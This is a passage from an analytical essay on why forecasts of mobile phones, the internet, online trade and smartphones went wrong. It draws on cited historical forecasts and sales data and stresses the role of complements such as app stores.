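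Reports from the time are hard to reconcile with the story. Shortly before the Chicago launch, Time's *Why So Many Are Going Beep!* reported that AT&T alone expected to sign up 1.5 million customers by 1990. The industry's trade association thought as many as 3 million mobile phones might be in use by then, up from 180,000. That was a good forecast, since the Los Angeles Times' *No Cords, No Wires, No Limits* (1990) reported more than 3 million cellular subscribers that February.

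AT&T may have had several forecasts at once, or people may have misdated the famous one. In *Mobile phones*, a Fortune article, Leinster (1984) expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990. According to a 1999 trade-press article excerpted in *#TBT* (Hill, 2020), many early estimates for 1990 were below a million. A forecast of 900,000 for 1990 would therefore have been ordinary, and someone retelling the story could have changed the date to 2000. This is only a guess, and some forecasts for 2000 really were very low. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted just over 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. According to RCR Wireless News, even that seemed boastful. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that the country had passed 2 million in 1988.

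There is better evidence for AT&T's pessimism than for the number. Richard Snyder, who ran its cellular systems unit, told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that the company had thought cellular would never be a big deal and had been "dead wrong."

It is less clear that a forecast led AT&T to give up its cellular licences when the government broke up the company in 1984. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, describes the episode as "urban legend" and reports two other explanations. AT&T may have traded cellular away to strengthen itself in other markets, or assumed that the government would not let it keep the licences. A government lawyer on the case recalled that the settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked about it at the press conference, AT&T's executives conferred and then announced that the local phone companies would get cellular.

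Even 900,000 subscribers could look like a large business. In Covell's account, that figure drew McCaw into cellular. At the average bill of $125 a month that Time expected, they would pay about $1.35 billion a year. McCaw's cable television company then had annual revenue of $5 million.

### Forecasts from the 1990s

*Forecasting the mobile communications market* (Kelly, 1996) provides much better evidence. Tim Kelly, who was head of operations analysis at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compared forecasts that the trade press had published around 1991 and 1992 with what had happened since.

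One consultancy expected 1.9 million Europeans to subscribe to networks using GSM, the new digital standard, by 1995. More than 7 million had subscribed by the middle of that year. Three other firms predicted that Europe would have between 11.5 and 20 million cellular subscribers of all kinds by 2000, but it already had more than 19 million in mid-1995. Another forecaster expected the market to grow by 15% a year, which would have made it about 75% larger between 1991 and 1995. Worldwide, it grew by 48.8% a year and became almost five times as large.

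Kelly chose these examples to illustrate what he called "a decade of getting it wrong", so they may not be typical. His second table avoids this problem because he presented it in March 1996, before anyone could know the outcome. It lists five forecasts from 1995 of the number of subscribers worldwide in 2000. According to later ITU statistics, the actual number was about 740 million.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 | Implied growth per year | Outcome divided by forecast |
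|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 3.7 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 3.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 2.8 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 2.5 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 2.1 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to MTA-EMCI, which left out a newer type of digital service called PCS. Still, all five forecasts were much too low, and they came from organisations that knew the industry well and in most cases sold to it. All of them assumed that growth would slow. If the market had kept growing by 48.8% a year from Kelly's estimate of just under 80 million at the end of 1995, it would have reached about 580 million in 2000, which is closer to the actual figure than any of the five forecasts.

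Forecasters had reason to expect a slowdown, because sales of most consumer products follow an S-curve, in which the growth rate rises and then declines for good. Mobile phones seemed to be following this curve until early 1993, when growth picked up again in almost every country. In the United States, according to Sheth and Sisodia, growth fell to 32% in 1992 and rebounded to 46% in 1993. Kelly considers this "double peak" one of the main reasons forecasts only two years old were already useless. Anyone who fitted an S-curve to the 1992 data would have mistaken a temporary slowdown for the start of saturation.

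American forecasts also remained too low, but by a smaller margin. In 1993 analysts projected about 36 million subscribers by the end of 1997, but RCR Wireless News reported that the actual total was 57 million. Its article *60 Million Plus People Will Subscribe to Cellular by 2000, EMCI Predicts* describes a 1995 forecast of 80 million cellular and PCS users, about a quarter below the actual number.

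Some hopes for mobile services were too high. In 1990 the Los Angeles Times expected Telepoint to be among the first of the new technologies to emerge. Telepoint was a British system of pocket phones that worked only near a relay station. Kelly reports that it flopped in the United Kingdom but did well in Hong Kong and Singapore.

### Why so many people subscribed

In 1984 a car phone cost about $2,500 with installation, and the only portable phone cost more than $4,000. John Roach, the head of the electronics retailer Tandy, told Leinster that apart from cars, goods reach a mass market only when they cost less than $1,000. Car phones soon cost less than that. Stars and Stripes reported that the average price of a car or mobile phone, including installation, had fallen from about $2,000 to $400 in six years. By around 1994 the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, and many carriers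 gave them away with a service contract.

The phones also became much easier to carry. AT&T had planned cellular as a better service for moving vehicles, and the networks of 1984 mainly served phones installed in cars. The typical phone lost more than half its weight between 1992 and 1994 alone. In the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*, Rudy Krolopp, who helped design the handset used for the first commercial call, credited semiconductors. Smaller and more powerful chips let designers fit more into less space.

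Leinster's forecast offers a rough way to isolate the effect of price. It predicted nearly a million subscribers by 1990 even if the cost of subscribing did not fall. Phones became about 80% cheaper, and the actual number of subscribers was more than three times the forecast. The price drop probably does not explain the whole difference, because service also spread from eight metropolitan areas in July 1984 to 306 markets by 1988 (Automotive Fleet, 1988).

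Calls themselves did not become cheap as quickly in the United States. The FCC allowed only two carriers in each area, and in at least two thirds of areas they charged nearly the same prices. Average revenue per subscriber did fall, from $197 a month in 1985 to about $70 in 1994, but Sheth and Sisodia link the decline to new subscribers who made fewer calls. Businesses bought 71% of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users.

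Kelly also emphasises costs, along with market rules, in explaining growth in other countries. Germany and Italy had each begun with a national standard that few other countries used, so manufacturers could not produce phones and base stations in large numbers. Both markets grew rapidly after switching to standards that other countries shared. Germany adopted GSM, which was digital, but Italy's new standard was analogue, so the size of the equipment market seems to have mattered as well as the technology. In some countries, digital networks also relieved congestion. One planned for southern California was expected to more than quadruple the system's capacity.

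Competition had a large effect in Japan. From April 1994 the government let customers buy their own handsets, new operators entered in 1995, and the established operators cut their prices. Cellular subscribers rose from 4.3 million to 8.05 million in one year. In the Philippines, where five operators competed, a monthly mobile subscription with twenty minutes of calls cost less than half as much as a fixed line. Operators in several countries also introduced tariffs for people who made few calls, which brought in customers who had hardly figured in the early business plans.

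These changes were difficult to foresee because many of them depended on regulators. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a case study of the American industry, describes more than a decade of disputes over radio frequencies. In 1970 the FCC proposed 64 megahertz for a cellular system, but by 1982 it had cut this to 20. AT&T estimated that the reduction raised the cost of the network from about $650 per user to $1,600. Forecasters in the early 1980s had therefore recently seen regulators make the service more expensive.

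The forecasters had also considered price. From 1979 AT&T ran a trial network in Chicago with 2,000 paying customers, partly to estimate how demand from different kinds of business would respond to price. Such a trial could measure what a builder or a lawyer would pay for a car phone, but it could reveal little about demand for pocket phones among teenagers.

### How much of the error was due to missing complements

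Of the four sources of shortfall, improvement of the technology and falling prices account for most of the error. The typical customer changed greatly between 1984 and 2000, but most customers still bought a mobile phone to talk. In August 2000 the FCC described a wide range of mobile data services, but its examples were one-way pagers, satellite tracking of vehicles and wireless internet connections for portable computers, not programs that ran on phones. Text messages were already popular in Europe, but operators supplied them as part of the service, so they count as an improvement rather than a complement from outsiders.

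Early forecasters thought about complements but underestimated how far the price would fall. Leinster wrote in 1984 that many experts expected strong demand for stock prices, inventory data and sales orders over mobile phones, and that one manufacturer was developing a car alarm that would telephone the police. By 1990, subscriber numbers had passed Leinster's forecast, although few of these services were common on mobile phones.

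Mobile phones also had their most important complement, the ordinary telephone network, from the start. The first subscriber in Chicago could call anyone who had a telephone, so mobile phones did not need a critical mass of users, unlike the new communications services in Rohlfs's model.

Handsets are complements of a network, and companies such as Motorola and Oki made them for networks that other companies ran. A supporter of the ecosystem explanation could cite this as evidence, but every forecast of subscribers already assumed that each one would have a handset. Forecasters misjudged the handset's price and size. More subscribers to a shared standard probably also led to larger production runs, cheaper phones and then more subscribers. Such a feedback loop can multiply sales in the same way as the apps in the earlier worked example, even if nobody invents a new complement.

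Ecosystems better explain why forecasters underestimated mobile phones if the term includes regulators, as Kapoor and Klueter propose. A forecaster in 1983 would then have needed to predict new frequencies, shared standards and the entry of more operators, none of which any one company controlled. If regulators are excluded, mobile telephony before 2000 is weak evidence that forecasters overlook complements.

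The forecasts also predicted the number of subscribers, not the value of what each could do with a phone. A lawyer with a car phone in 1984 and a smartphone owner with fifty apps each count as one subscriber, so even a perfect forecast of subscriber numbers would have missed most of the value that apps later added.

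## Forecasts of the internet and the web in the 1990s

Some of the worst forecasts about the internet came from people who knew it well. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who dismissed online shopping in February 1995, had used computer networks for twenty years and caught a hacker on one. Robert Metcalfe, who predicted that December that the internet would collapse in 1996, had invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. Paul Krugman, who in 1998 compared the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's, claimed no special knowledge of technology but later won the Nobel prize in economics.

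The internet joins many separate computer networks. The World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that runs on the internet, dates from around 1990. The general public discovered it in about 1995, once browsers had made the pages easy to view. Most home users connected through a telephone modem. At 28.8 kilobits per second, a good speed for the time, a one-megabyte photograph took more than four and a half minutes to download.

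### What the sceptics argued

Stoll's article ran in Newsweek under the headline "The Internet? Bah!", according to The 1995 Blog's *Re-reading Clifford Stoll’s 1995 Internet predictions* (2018). He argued that the internet would remain a poor substitute for shops, newspapers, teachers and friends. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* reprints the text but wrongly introduces it as a prediction that the internet would die after 1996.

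One of his reasons was a web search for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, which returned hundreds of files. After fifteen minutes he had found a biography by an eighth grader, a computer game that didn't work and a picture of a London monument. He also argued that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, whom he considered essential to commerce, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

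Stoll had heard of the likely remedies but did not believe in them. Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* collects his other statements from 1995, several of them from his book *Silicon Snake Oil*. He called digital cash "funny money" and expected extra capacity to fill up with traffic, as new roads do. In *Digerati*, a book of interviews, Stoll (1996) responded to repeated promises of faster connections by saying that the Titanic might still reach New York too. Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, replied in the same book that Stoll sometimes underestimated how well the industry would remove such limitations over the next few years.

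Metcalfe's forecast, in the trade magazine InfoWorld, also assumed that the internet would lack things it needed. In his reasoning, much of which Elon University preserves, he argued that customers paid a flat monthly fee however much they used the internet, so their growing traffic would not pay for the new capacity it required. Local telephone companies had monopolies and little reason to sell faster connections to homes. Each online payment cost at least 50 cents to process, which ruled out small purchases. He expected that computers would either fail to deliver video, and the internet would lose momentum, or succeed and overload the network.

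The internet kept running, and in April 1997 Metcalfe ate the column in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. Reuters' *Sage who warned of Net's collapse eats his words* reports that he first tried to eat a cake iced to look like the column instead, but the audience booed. By then he defined a collapse as a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. Metcalfe (1997), in *Eating My Collapse Column*, put the worst outage of 1996, at the service provider America Online, at 118 million lost hours. He apologised, but stood by his view that internet providers needed to cooperate more.

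Some engineers thought Metcalfe had been partly right. Kent England, replying to him on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, said he was right about four of his ten reasons. One was that online commerce would not take off. England thought this was largely true in April 1997, though he wondered whether Amazon might prove it wrong.

Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, mainly attacked forecasts that had been too optimistic. In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn had listed 100 innovations as very likely by 2000. Krugman counted about a third that had happened, mostly in information processing, and could not think of an important invention that Kahn had missed. He argued that computers had become far more powerful without becoming comparably more useful, and that information technology employed no more than 3 or 4% of American workers.

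The fax comparison appeared in a list of short predictions beside the article. Krugman's one argument for it was that most connections in a network are worthless, because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He was responding to "Metcalfe's law", the claim that a network's value grows in proportion to the number of possible connections between its members. A network of *n* people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the membership roughly quadruples the number of connections.

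Krugman's objection to Metcalfe's law, that most people have nothing to say to each other, is fair, but it concerns only direct network effects. People can buy books online without having anything to say to other users. Much of the web's growth came from an indirect network effect, in which more users attracted more websites and more websites attracted more users. Krugman compared the internet to a fax machine, and Stoll called it an "uppity telephone system". Both judged it as a version of an older technology, as did the engineers who expected radio to fill the gaps between telephone wires.

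Krugman later told the fact-checking site Snopes that he couldn't remember writing the article, and that he had been trying to be provocative and "got it wrong". Twenty-five years after the forecast, he again conceded that he had been wrong about the internet's growth but defended his prediction about its economic effect. American productivity grew somewhat faster from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and then slowed, so there was no great boom over the 25 years as a whole. He suggested that washing machines may have mattered as much as broadband.

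This defence sets a much harder test by comparing the internet with electricity instead of the fax machine. An invention can have much less effect than electricity and still do far more for the economy than the fax machine did. The productivity figures also cover the whole economy, so they cannot isolate the internet's contribution, but they do count against the forecasters who expected it to transform economic growth.

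### How unusual the sceptics were

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* gives some idea of how common such views were. In 2003 Janna Anderson, a professor at the university, and 65 students gathered more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people had made about the future of networks between 1990 and 1995. The database includes Stoll and Metcalfe but not Krugman, whose forecast came too late.

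Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, found that most of these people spoke in favour of the new technology, and named Stoll as one of five people who led the public opposition. Many of the enthusiasts overestimated its effects, predicting the end of books, television, big corporations, political parties and conventional schools.

The database cannot show how often forecasts were too low, because its compilers did not mark any prediction as right or wrong. They also began with a list of 200 "Internet personalities", who were probably keener on the internet than most people. The database does suggest that Stoll was arguing against the prevailing opinion. In a 2010 comment reprinted in Boing Boing's *Time's infamous "cyberporn" scare story author looks back 20 years later*, he admitted his mistake and recalled speaking "against the tide of futuristic commentary".

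The press was often right too. Money's *8 Amazing Things People Said When Online Shopping Was Born 20 Years* finds that many writers in 1994 already expected online shopping to be cheaper and more convenient, though they worried about fraud and hackers.

### How Stoll's objections were met

Stoll described the web of early 1995 accurately. Each of his practical complaints named something that was missing, and other people supplied it.

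| Stoll's complaint | Complement that answered it | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can find anything | Search engines | AltaVista in 1995, Google in 1998 |
| There is no safe way to pay | Encryption in web browsers | 1995, with a stronger version in 1996 |
| Buyers cannot trust sellers | Public ratings of sellers | eBay in 1996 |
| Pages take too long to load | Home broadband | Rare in 2000, in about half of American homes by 2007 |

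Services that addressed Stoll's objections began to appear within months. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) notes that by the end of 1995 Amazon had opened, AltaVista had made searching easier and Alaska Airlines had begun selling tickets online. AltaVista indexed the full text of millions of pages, so a search for Trafalgar could find relevant pages, though often among many irrelevant ones. Google improved the order of the results by using the links between pages, which had confused Stoll, as recommendations, and by giving more weight to links from pages that many others linked to.

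Payment was partly a technical problem. Shoppers had reason to worry about theft. A May 1995 newspaper article in Elon University's database mentions a hacker accused of taking 20,000 card numbers from an internet service. Netscape, which made the leading browser, developed a method called SSL to protect card numbers. The browser and the shop's computer agree on a secret key and use it to scramble the number so that anyone who intercepts the message cannot read it.

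Encryption protects a card number on its way to the shop, but it does not stop the seller from cheating. Stoll had made this point when he wrote that authentication software would never inspire the trust of a face-to-face sale. The auction site eBay addressed the problem by letting buyers and sellers rate each other in public. A seller with hundreds of good ratings would lose future sales by cheating, which made buying from a stranger less risky. At least one person had foreseen something similar, proposing in an early entry in Elon University's database that shoppers post reviews of their purchases on an "Internet Better Business Bureau" page.

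Broadband took much longer because telephone and cable companies had to upgrade their lines district by district. Stoll's forecast that video on demand would remain a dream therefore looked reasonable for about ten years. Broadband is also the hardest of the four to classify, because it is a complement of the web but an improvement of the internet itself.

Metcalfe identified real obstacles but was wrong about what would remove them. Elon University records his view that without cheap systems for very small payments there would be little online commerce, "except, maybe, but probably not, some advertising". Such systems never became common, but online shops took credit cards, and advertising paid for search engines and much else.

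Network World's *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997) ridiculed the idea that the whole internet could collapse, but warned that a shortage of fibre might still seriously constrain network capacity. During the late-1990s boom, investors put so much money into new fibre that much of it lay unused after the crash of 2000. Forecasts that overstated demand had helped attract funding for a complement that Metcalfe had thought nobody would finance.

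### Forecasts of online trade

Forecasts of online sales can be checked against actual sales, and the early ones for shopping were fairly accurate. A 1994 article by Larry Press, excerpted by Elon University, cites a forecast by the research firm Forrester that online shopping would reach $4.8 billion by 1998. Online shopping was worth about $200 million a year when the article was written. Press added that success would require new methods of distribution, such as local delivery companies, so he explicitly counted on complements that did not yet exist.

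*Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues* (Cox, 1998) gives an estimate by another research firm, eMarketer, that put online shopping revenues for 1998 at $4.5 billion worldwide. Forrester's forecast was close to this, though the two firms may have counted different things. Forrester had expected sales to grow 24-fold in four years, or 121% a year.

The $200 million figure also casts some doubt on Stoll's remark about the mall. It comes to about $17 million a month, which is probably more than a mall sells in an afternoon, although some of these sales may have gone through private online services rather than the internet.

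eMarketer's own forecasts sounded extravagant but turned out too low. It expected worldwide online retail sales of $7.7 billion in 1999. The first official statistics, which appear in U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*, put sales at $15 billion in the United States alone. For 2002 eMarketer predicted $35.3 billion worldwide, and the American figure was about $45 billion, judging by the online share of retail sales. Official retail figures also leave out travel bookings and stockbroking, as Internet News' *Gov’s E-Commerce Stats Surging* points out, so total spending by consumers was higher still.

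The forecasts that proved too high were mostly about trade between businesses. In early 2000 the research firm Forrester predicted that American companies would sell each other $2.7 trillion of goods online in 2004. Gartner, another research firm, expected worldwide online trade between businesses to grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. Many people expected much of this trade to pass through online marketplaces, where companies could compare offers from many suppliers.

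According to the U.S. Census Bureau, American wholesalers made $825 billion of online sales in 2004. Manufacturers' online shipments rose substantially in 2005 to $1,266 billion, so the combined total for 2004 was below $2.1 trillion. Forrester's figure was therefore more than a quarter too high.

Even that comparison makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the official figures include electronic data interchange (EDI), in which companies' computers exchange orders in a fixed format, usually over private networks. Large firms had used EDI long before the web. Gartner's starting figure for the whole world in 1999 was less than a third of the $485 billion that the U.S. Census Bureau counted for American manufacturers alone, so Gartner must have left out most EDI. In 2005 the Census Bureau found, from evidence on wholesalers, that online trade between businesses still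 relied "overwhelmingly" on EDI. The new trade over the open internet, which the forecasts were mainly about, must have been much smaller than the official total.

By 2007 manufacturers' online shipments had reached $1,856 billion. If wholesalers sold at least as much online as they had in 2004, the total was close to the $2.7 trillion Forrester had forecast for 2004. Forrester was roughly right about how much trade would become electronic, but the U.S. Census Bureau reported that the dominant system was still electronic data interchange (EDI), which is older than the web.

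### Why the same technology was both underestimated and overestimated

Gartner's forecast implied growth of 119% a year, almost the same as the 121% in Forrester's 1994 forecast for shopping, but only the shopping forecast came true. Online shops needed a few million people with a browser and a credit card to reach $4.8 billion. Reaching $7.29 trillion would have required companies all over the world to change how they bought supplies, link the new systems to their accounts and persuade their suppliers to do the same. Factory owners faced a similar task when they replaced line shafts with motors. Companies that already used EDI with their main suppliers also had less to gain from the new marketplaces, because EDI was a substitute for them.

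The earlier formula for the value of a technology and its complements, V = ax + by + cxy, shows how forecasts of one technology can be too low or too high. Let a, b and c equal 1 again, and suppose that after five years the quality of the technology, *x*, has risen from 1 to 4. Its complements, *y*, have risen only from 1 to 2 and will take another ten years to reach 4. The true value after five years is 4 + 2 + 8 = 14. A sceptic who assumes the complements stay at 1 predicts 9. An enthusiast who assumes they will already have reached 4 predicts 24, which is correct for year fifteen, but the error in year five is 10, twice the sceptic's.

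Stoll underestimated the internet in 1995, while the business forecasters of 2000 seem to have overestimated it, judging by their growth rates. Their apparent overestimate also fits Amara's law, the common saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

Whether Stoll's skepticism about online shopping looks justified depends on the date of the comparison. In 1996 he expected the great predictions of online malls to have "evaporated into thin air" within five or six years. In 2001, after many internet companies had failed, 1.1% of American retail sales were online, according to *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 17.1%. Online sales in that quarter were $340.2 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly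 Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

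## Smartphones and the technology lists that missed them

Since 2001 *Technology Review*, the magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has published lists of ten emerging technologies that its editors expect to change the economy and daily life. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Jeffrey Funk (2017) checked the first four lists, from 2001 and 2003 to 2005. The editors chose all 40 technologies before anyone could know the outcome, so the lists avoid the main weakness of Rosenberg's cases, which is that he picked them for their later importance.

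Funk searched for summaries of market research reports and recorded each technology's sales, mostly for 2015. He dropped seven picks, such as "enviromatics" and "untangling code", because he found no market reports on them and thought the terms too vague to define a product. Of the other 33 technologies, 21 had sales below $1 billion and only four had sales above $10 billion: data mining (which Funk looked up as "big data"), smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage.

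He then looked through the business press for technologies that had passed $10 billion in sales by 2015 but had never appeared on a list. He counted a technology as missed only if the form that later succeeded reached the market after 2003. He found eight. Smartphones had sales of $400 billion, cloud computing $175 billion, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with network connections) $130 billion and tablet computers $60 billion. Social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable devices each had sales between $13 billion and $24 billion.

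The result of four hits and eight misses depends heavily on how Funk counted. He found the misses by starting from known successes, and a magazine that names ten technologies a year will always leave some out. The 2003 list also included grid computing, which pools the power of many networked computers, and wireless sensor networks. Funk treated these as separate technologies with small markets, and counted cloud computing and the Internet of Things as misses. A more generous judge might treat the two listed technologies as early names for much the same things, which would change the result to six hits and six misses.

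It is also doubtful that smartphones count as a miss. Funk dates them from the iPhone in 2007, but owners of the Treo 180 could already download and install small programs in 2002, according to Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009). The lists' editors probably knew that phones were turning into computers, since their 2005 list included cell-phone viruses.

The date of the count also matters. Natural language processing, a 2001 pick, had sales of less than $5 billion in 2015, but the field later produced today's chatbots. Funk replies that a forecast more than 10 or 15 years ahead is of little use to anyone deciding what to fund. The magazine has since made more modest claims. MIT Technology Review (2020) joked that editors who could really pick winners would start an investment fund, and said the purpose of futurism is to challenge assumptions about the present.

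### Laboratory science and better components

Funk thinks the lists were poor because the editors relied on university experts. Each pick came with a page on the underlying science and its leading researchers, and many of the names, such as glycomics and metabolomics, sound like research fields. Experts tend to think of what their colleagues discuss, and university scientists earn their reputations by explaining phenomena, so they would expect new technologies to begin with a scientific advance.

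Companies assembled smartphones and e-books from parts that had been improving for decades, including processors, memory and displays, so the products needed no new science of their own. Funk estimates that such chips improve by 30 to 40% a year over the long run. He recommends watching such components and asking which products they will soon make affordable. For example, Apple's reliance on apps became practical only once flash memory, which stores data without power, was cheap and plentiful.

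Whether the editors made the same mistake as forecasters who overlook complements depends on which technology we consider. For a maker of flash memory in 2003, the smartphone was a complement that someone else had yet to invent, like the new hearing aid in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of chips. Anyone who valued flash memory by its uses at the time was making a standalone forecast. For a phone maker, though, memory is a component, so better and cheaper memory counts as an improvement in the phone and a fall in its price. Funk attributes the shortfall mostly to these two factors and gives outside developers little role.

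Funk did not test the explanation. He points out that all four successful picks benefited from better components or a faster internet, but so did many products that failed, and he leaves the accuracy of component-based forecasts to later research. Leaving smartphones off a list is also different from predicting that few people will buy them. To see whether forecasters predicted that, we need forecasts of the iPhone itself.

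### What Steve Ballmer predicted

The best-known dismissal of the iPhone came from Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft. In April 2007, two months before the phone went on sale, he told USA Today's David Lieberman (2007) that there was "no chance" of it getting significant market share. People usually quote the line without the argument Ballmer gave for it.

Lieberman had asked whether Ballmer wanted people to feel as passionate about Microsoft's products as they did about Apple's. Ballmer answered that he wanted products for everybody and would not trade 96% of the market for 4%, presumably meaning personal computers. He called the iPhone a "$500 subsidized item" that might make Apple a lot of money. But the world bought 1.3 billion phones a year, he said, and he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60, 70 or 80% of them than have the 2 or 3% Apple might get.

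That estimate was higher than Apple's own target. When Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, introduced the iPhone in January 2007, he aimed for 1% of the world market in 2008, or about 10 million phones. Apple sold more than 13 million that year.

Ballmer's figure also held up for longer than his reputation suggests. In early 2010, Mark Booth mocked him on the MacRumors forum, pointing out that Apple had just sold 8.75 million iPhones in one quarter. That amounts to 35 million a year, or 2.7% of 1.3 billion, so Apple's share was still within Ballmer's range almost three years after the interview.

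By 2015 the iPhone's share was well above Ballmer's estimate. According to Gartner (2015), people bought nearly 478 million mobile phones of all kinds in the third quarter of that year, and about 46 million of them, or 9.6%, were iPhones. Android, the operating system that Google supplies to many manufacturers, ran on 62.5% of the phones, and Microsoft's software ran on 1.2%. Ballmer was therefore right that software used by many phone makers would have the largest share, but that software was Google's.

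The main mistake Ballmer later admitted was about price. He told Bloomberg (2016) that he wished he had thought of having network operators subsidise phones, so that customers paid through the monthly bill. This does not quite fit his 2007 remarks, in which he already called the iPhone subsidised. The journalist Ina Fried objected that operators were already subsidising other smartphones, though by less (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2016). Ballmer seems to have known about subsidies but not how low they would bring the price. The first iPhones cost $499 and $599 (Gruber, 2007). In July 2008 Apple's next model, the iPhone 3G, sold for $199 with a two-year contract.

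Other sceptics in the industry also compared the iPhone with existing phones. Jim Balsillie, joint head of the company that made the BlackBerry, called it one more entrant in a busy market, according to Fortune (2017). Fortune (2008), a collection of failed predictions, quotes David Haskin of Computerworld, who expected "unspectacular" sales after the first rush. Even an investment note that recommended buying Apple's shares, also quoted in Fortune, valued the iPhone as a music player combined with a phone. None of these quotations mentions programs by outside developers.

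Apple did not expect to rely on such programs either. In a New York Times interview that Booth quotes, Jobs said that phones have to work, and "you can't do that if you load any software on them". At first, outside developers could only make websites that suited the iPhone's browser.

### The App Store

Apple changed its mind within a year and opened the App Store in July 2008. Owners of several older smartphones could already install outside programs, but developers had trouble reaching them. Sun's (2013) economic study of the American smartphone market, *Platform Openness Strategy*, explains that developers mainly had to sell through a network operator's own menu or persuade a phone maker or operator to install the program in advance. Few small firms could afford this. App stores cut the average time to put a program on sale from 68 days to 22, and the wait for payment from 82 days to 36.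 Apple charged developers $99 a year.

By January 2009 people had downloaded 500 million apps from Apple's App Store. In *iPhone App Store*, the web developer Jason Grigsby (2009) called the store the surprise of 2008 and recalled that its success had not seemed obvious at the start of that year. By July 2010 about 55,000 developers were writing for Apple's devices and Android. In January 2016 Apple announced that developers had earned nearly $40 billion from the store since it opened.

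The iPhone was selling well before the apps arrived, although these figures make them look like the obvious explanation for its success. Park (2007) reported in *In your face Steve Ballmer* that the iPhone had overtaken Microsoft's Windows Mobile in the United States in its first full quarter. In *Browsing as the killer app*, West and Mace attribute its early success to the web. Other companies were trying to build a separate internet for phones, while Apple treated the phone as another way to reach the existing one. Both writers know the industry from the inside, and Mace had worked for Apple and Palm (Pacific Standard, *Why the iPhone Won*).

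*How the iPhone is Changing the Wireless Industry* (2008) cites a survey from late 2007 in which iPhones accounted for 0.09% of web page views. That share was tiny, but it was 50% larger than the share for all devices running Windows CE, the decade-old basis of Windows Mobile. A blogger quoted in the paper attributed the iPhone's share to its browser and an unlimited data plan from AT&T.

The web is also a huge complement, but it already existed in 2007, so a standalone forecast could have included it, much as early forecasters of mobile phones could count on the telephone network. Sceptics who left it out didn't see how a better browser would let people use a complement they already had.

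Sales jumped when the App Store opened, but the iPhone 3G came out that same week, with a lower price and support for faster networks. *The Value of Branding in Two-Sided Platforms* (Sun, 2012) attributes the jump in July 2008, and another in July 2009, to the launch of new models. A sales chart alone cannot separate the effect of the apps from that of the new phones.

### An estimate of what apps were worth

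Sun used monthly American sales of 152 smartphone models from 2007 to 2009 to try to separate the effect of apps on a phone's value to buyers from the effects of its price, features and brand. Apps attract buyers, but popular phones also attract apps, so Sun predicted app numbers partly from the characteristics of rival phones. In the main estimate, a phone's value rises by 0.447 times the natural logarithm of its number of apps and falls by 1.41 for every $100 of its price.

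Converting these estimates to dollars shows that apps mattered a good deal to buyers by 2009. Doubling the number of apps raises a phone's appeal by 0.447 × ln 2 = 0.31, as much as a price cut of 0.31/1.41 × $100, or about $22. On average over the period, the iPhone had about 25,400 apps and the BlackBerry 730. By the same calculation, that difference was worth about $110, when an iPhone cost $276 on average.

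The estimate is fragile. Controlling for two major software updates reduced the estimated effect of apps by about a fifth, and adding more such controls made it statistically insignificant. The model also subtracts a fixed amount for having an app store at all. Taken literally, this means an average buyer would have preferred a phone with no app store to one whose store had fewer than about 350,000 apps, which is hard to believe.

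Sun's results for developers are more useful to a forecaster. For a given number of users, BlackBerry attracted only about one ninetieth as many apps as the iPhone. BlackBerry had the most users of the three main platforms, so under the usual account of indirect network effects it should have had the most apps. Sun attributes the gap to higher costs for developers, partly because BlackBerry's programming tools were hard to use. In the earlier worked example, BlackBerry would be the platform that needs far more users to support one app.

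In Sun's simulations, BlackBerry would have sold many more phones if developing for it had cost as little as developing for the iPhone, while opening the iPhone's store a year earlier would have made little lasting difference. Sun's "cost" includes anything that put developers off, such as a belief that BlackBerry would decline, so better tools alone might have helped less than the simulations suggest. A forecaster in 2007 who understood network effects and simply backed the platform with the most users would have chosen the wrong one.

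### The forecast for Windows Phone

Microsoft replaced Windows Mobile with a new system, Windows Phone, in 2010. In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace its own system, Symbian, with Windows Phone. The research firm IDC (2011) then predicted that Windows Phone would be the world's second-largest smartphone system by 2015. The table compares IDC's forecast with Gartner's (2016) sales figures for the last quarter of that year.

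| System | IDC's estimate for 2011 | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Sales in late 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 39.5% | 45.4% | 80.7% |
| Windows | 5.5% | 20.9% | 1.1% |
| iPhone | 15.7% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
| BlackBerry | 14.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

IDC expected Symbian's share to fall from 20.9% in 2011 to almost nothing, and Windows Phone's to reach 20.9%. In its published reasoning, IDC mentioned Nokia's hardware and Microsoft's "differentiated platform" but not apps. This standalone forecast for Windows Phone was far too high. When platforms compete, apps for one reduce demand for the others, so a forecaster who ignores apps will overestimate the platform that developers neglect.

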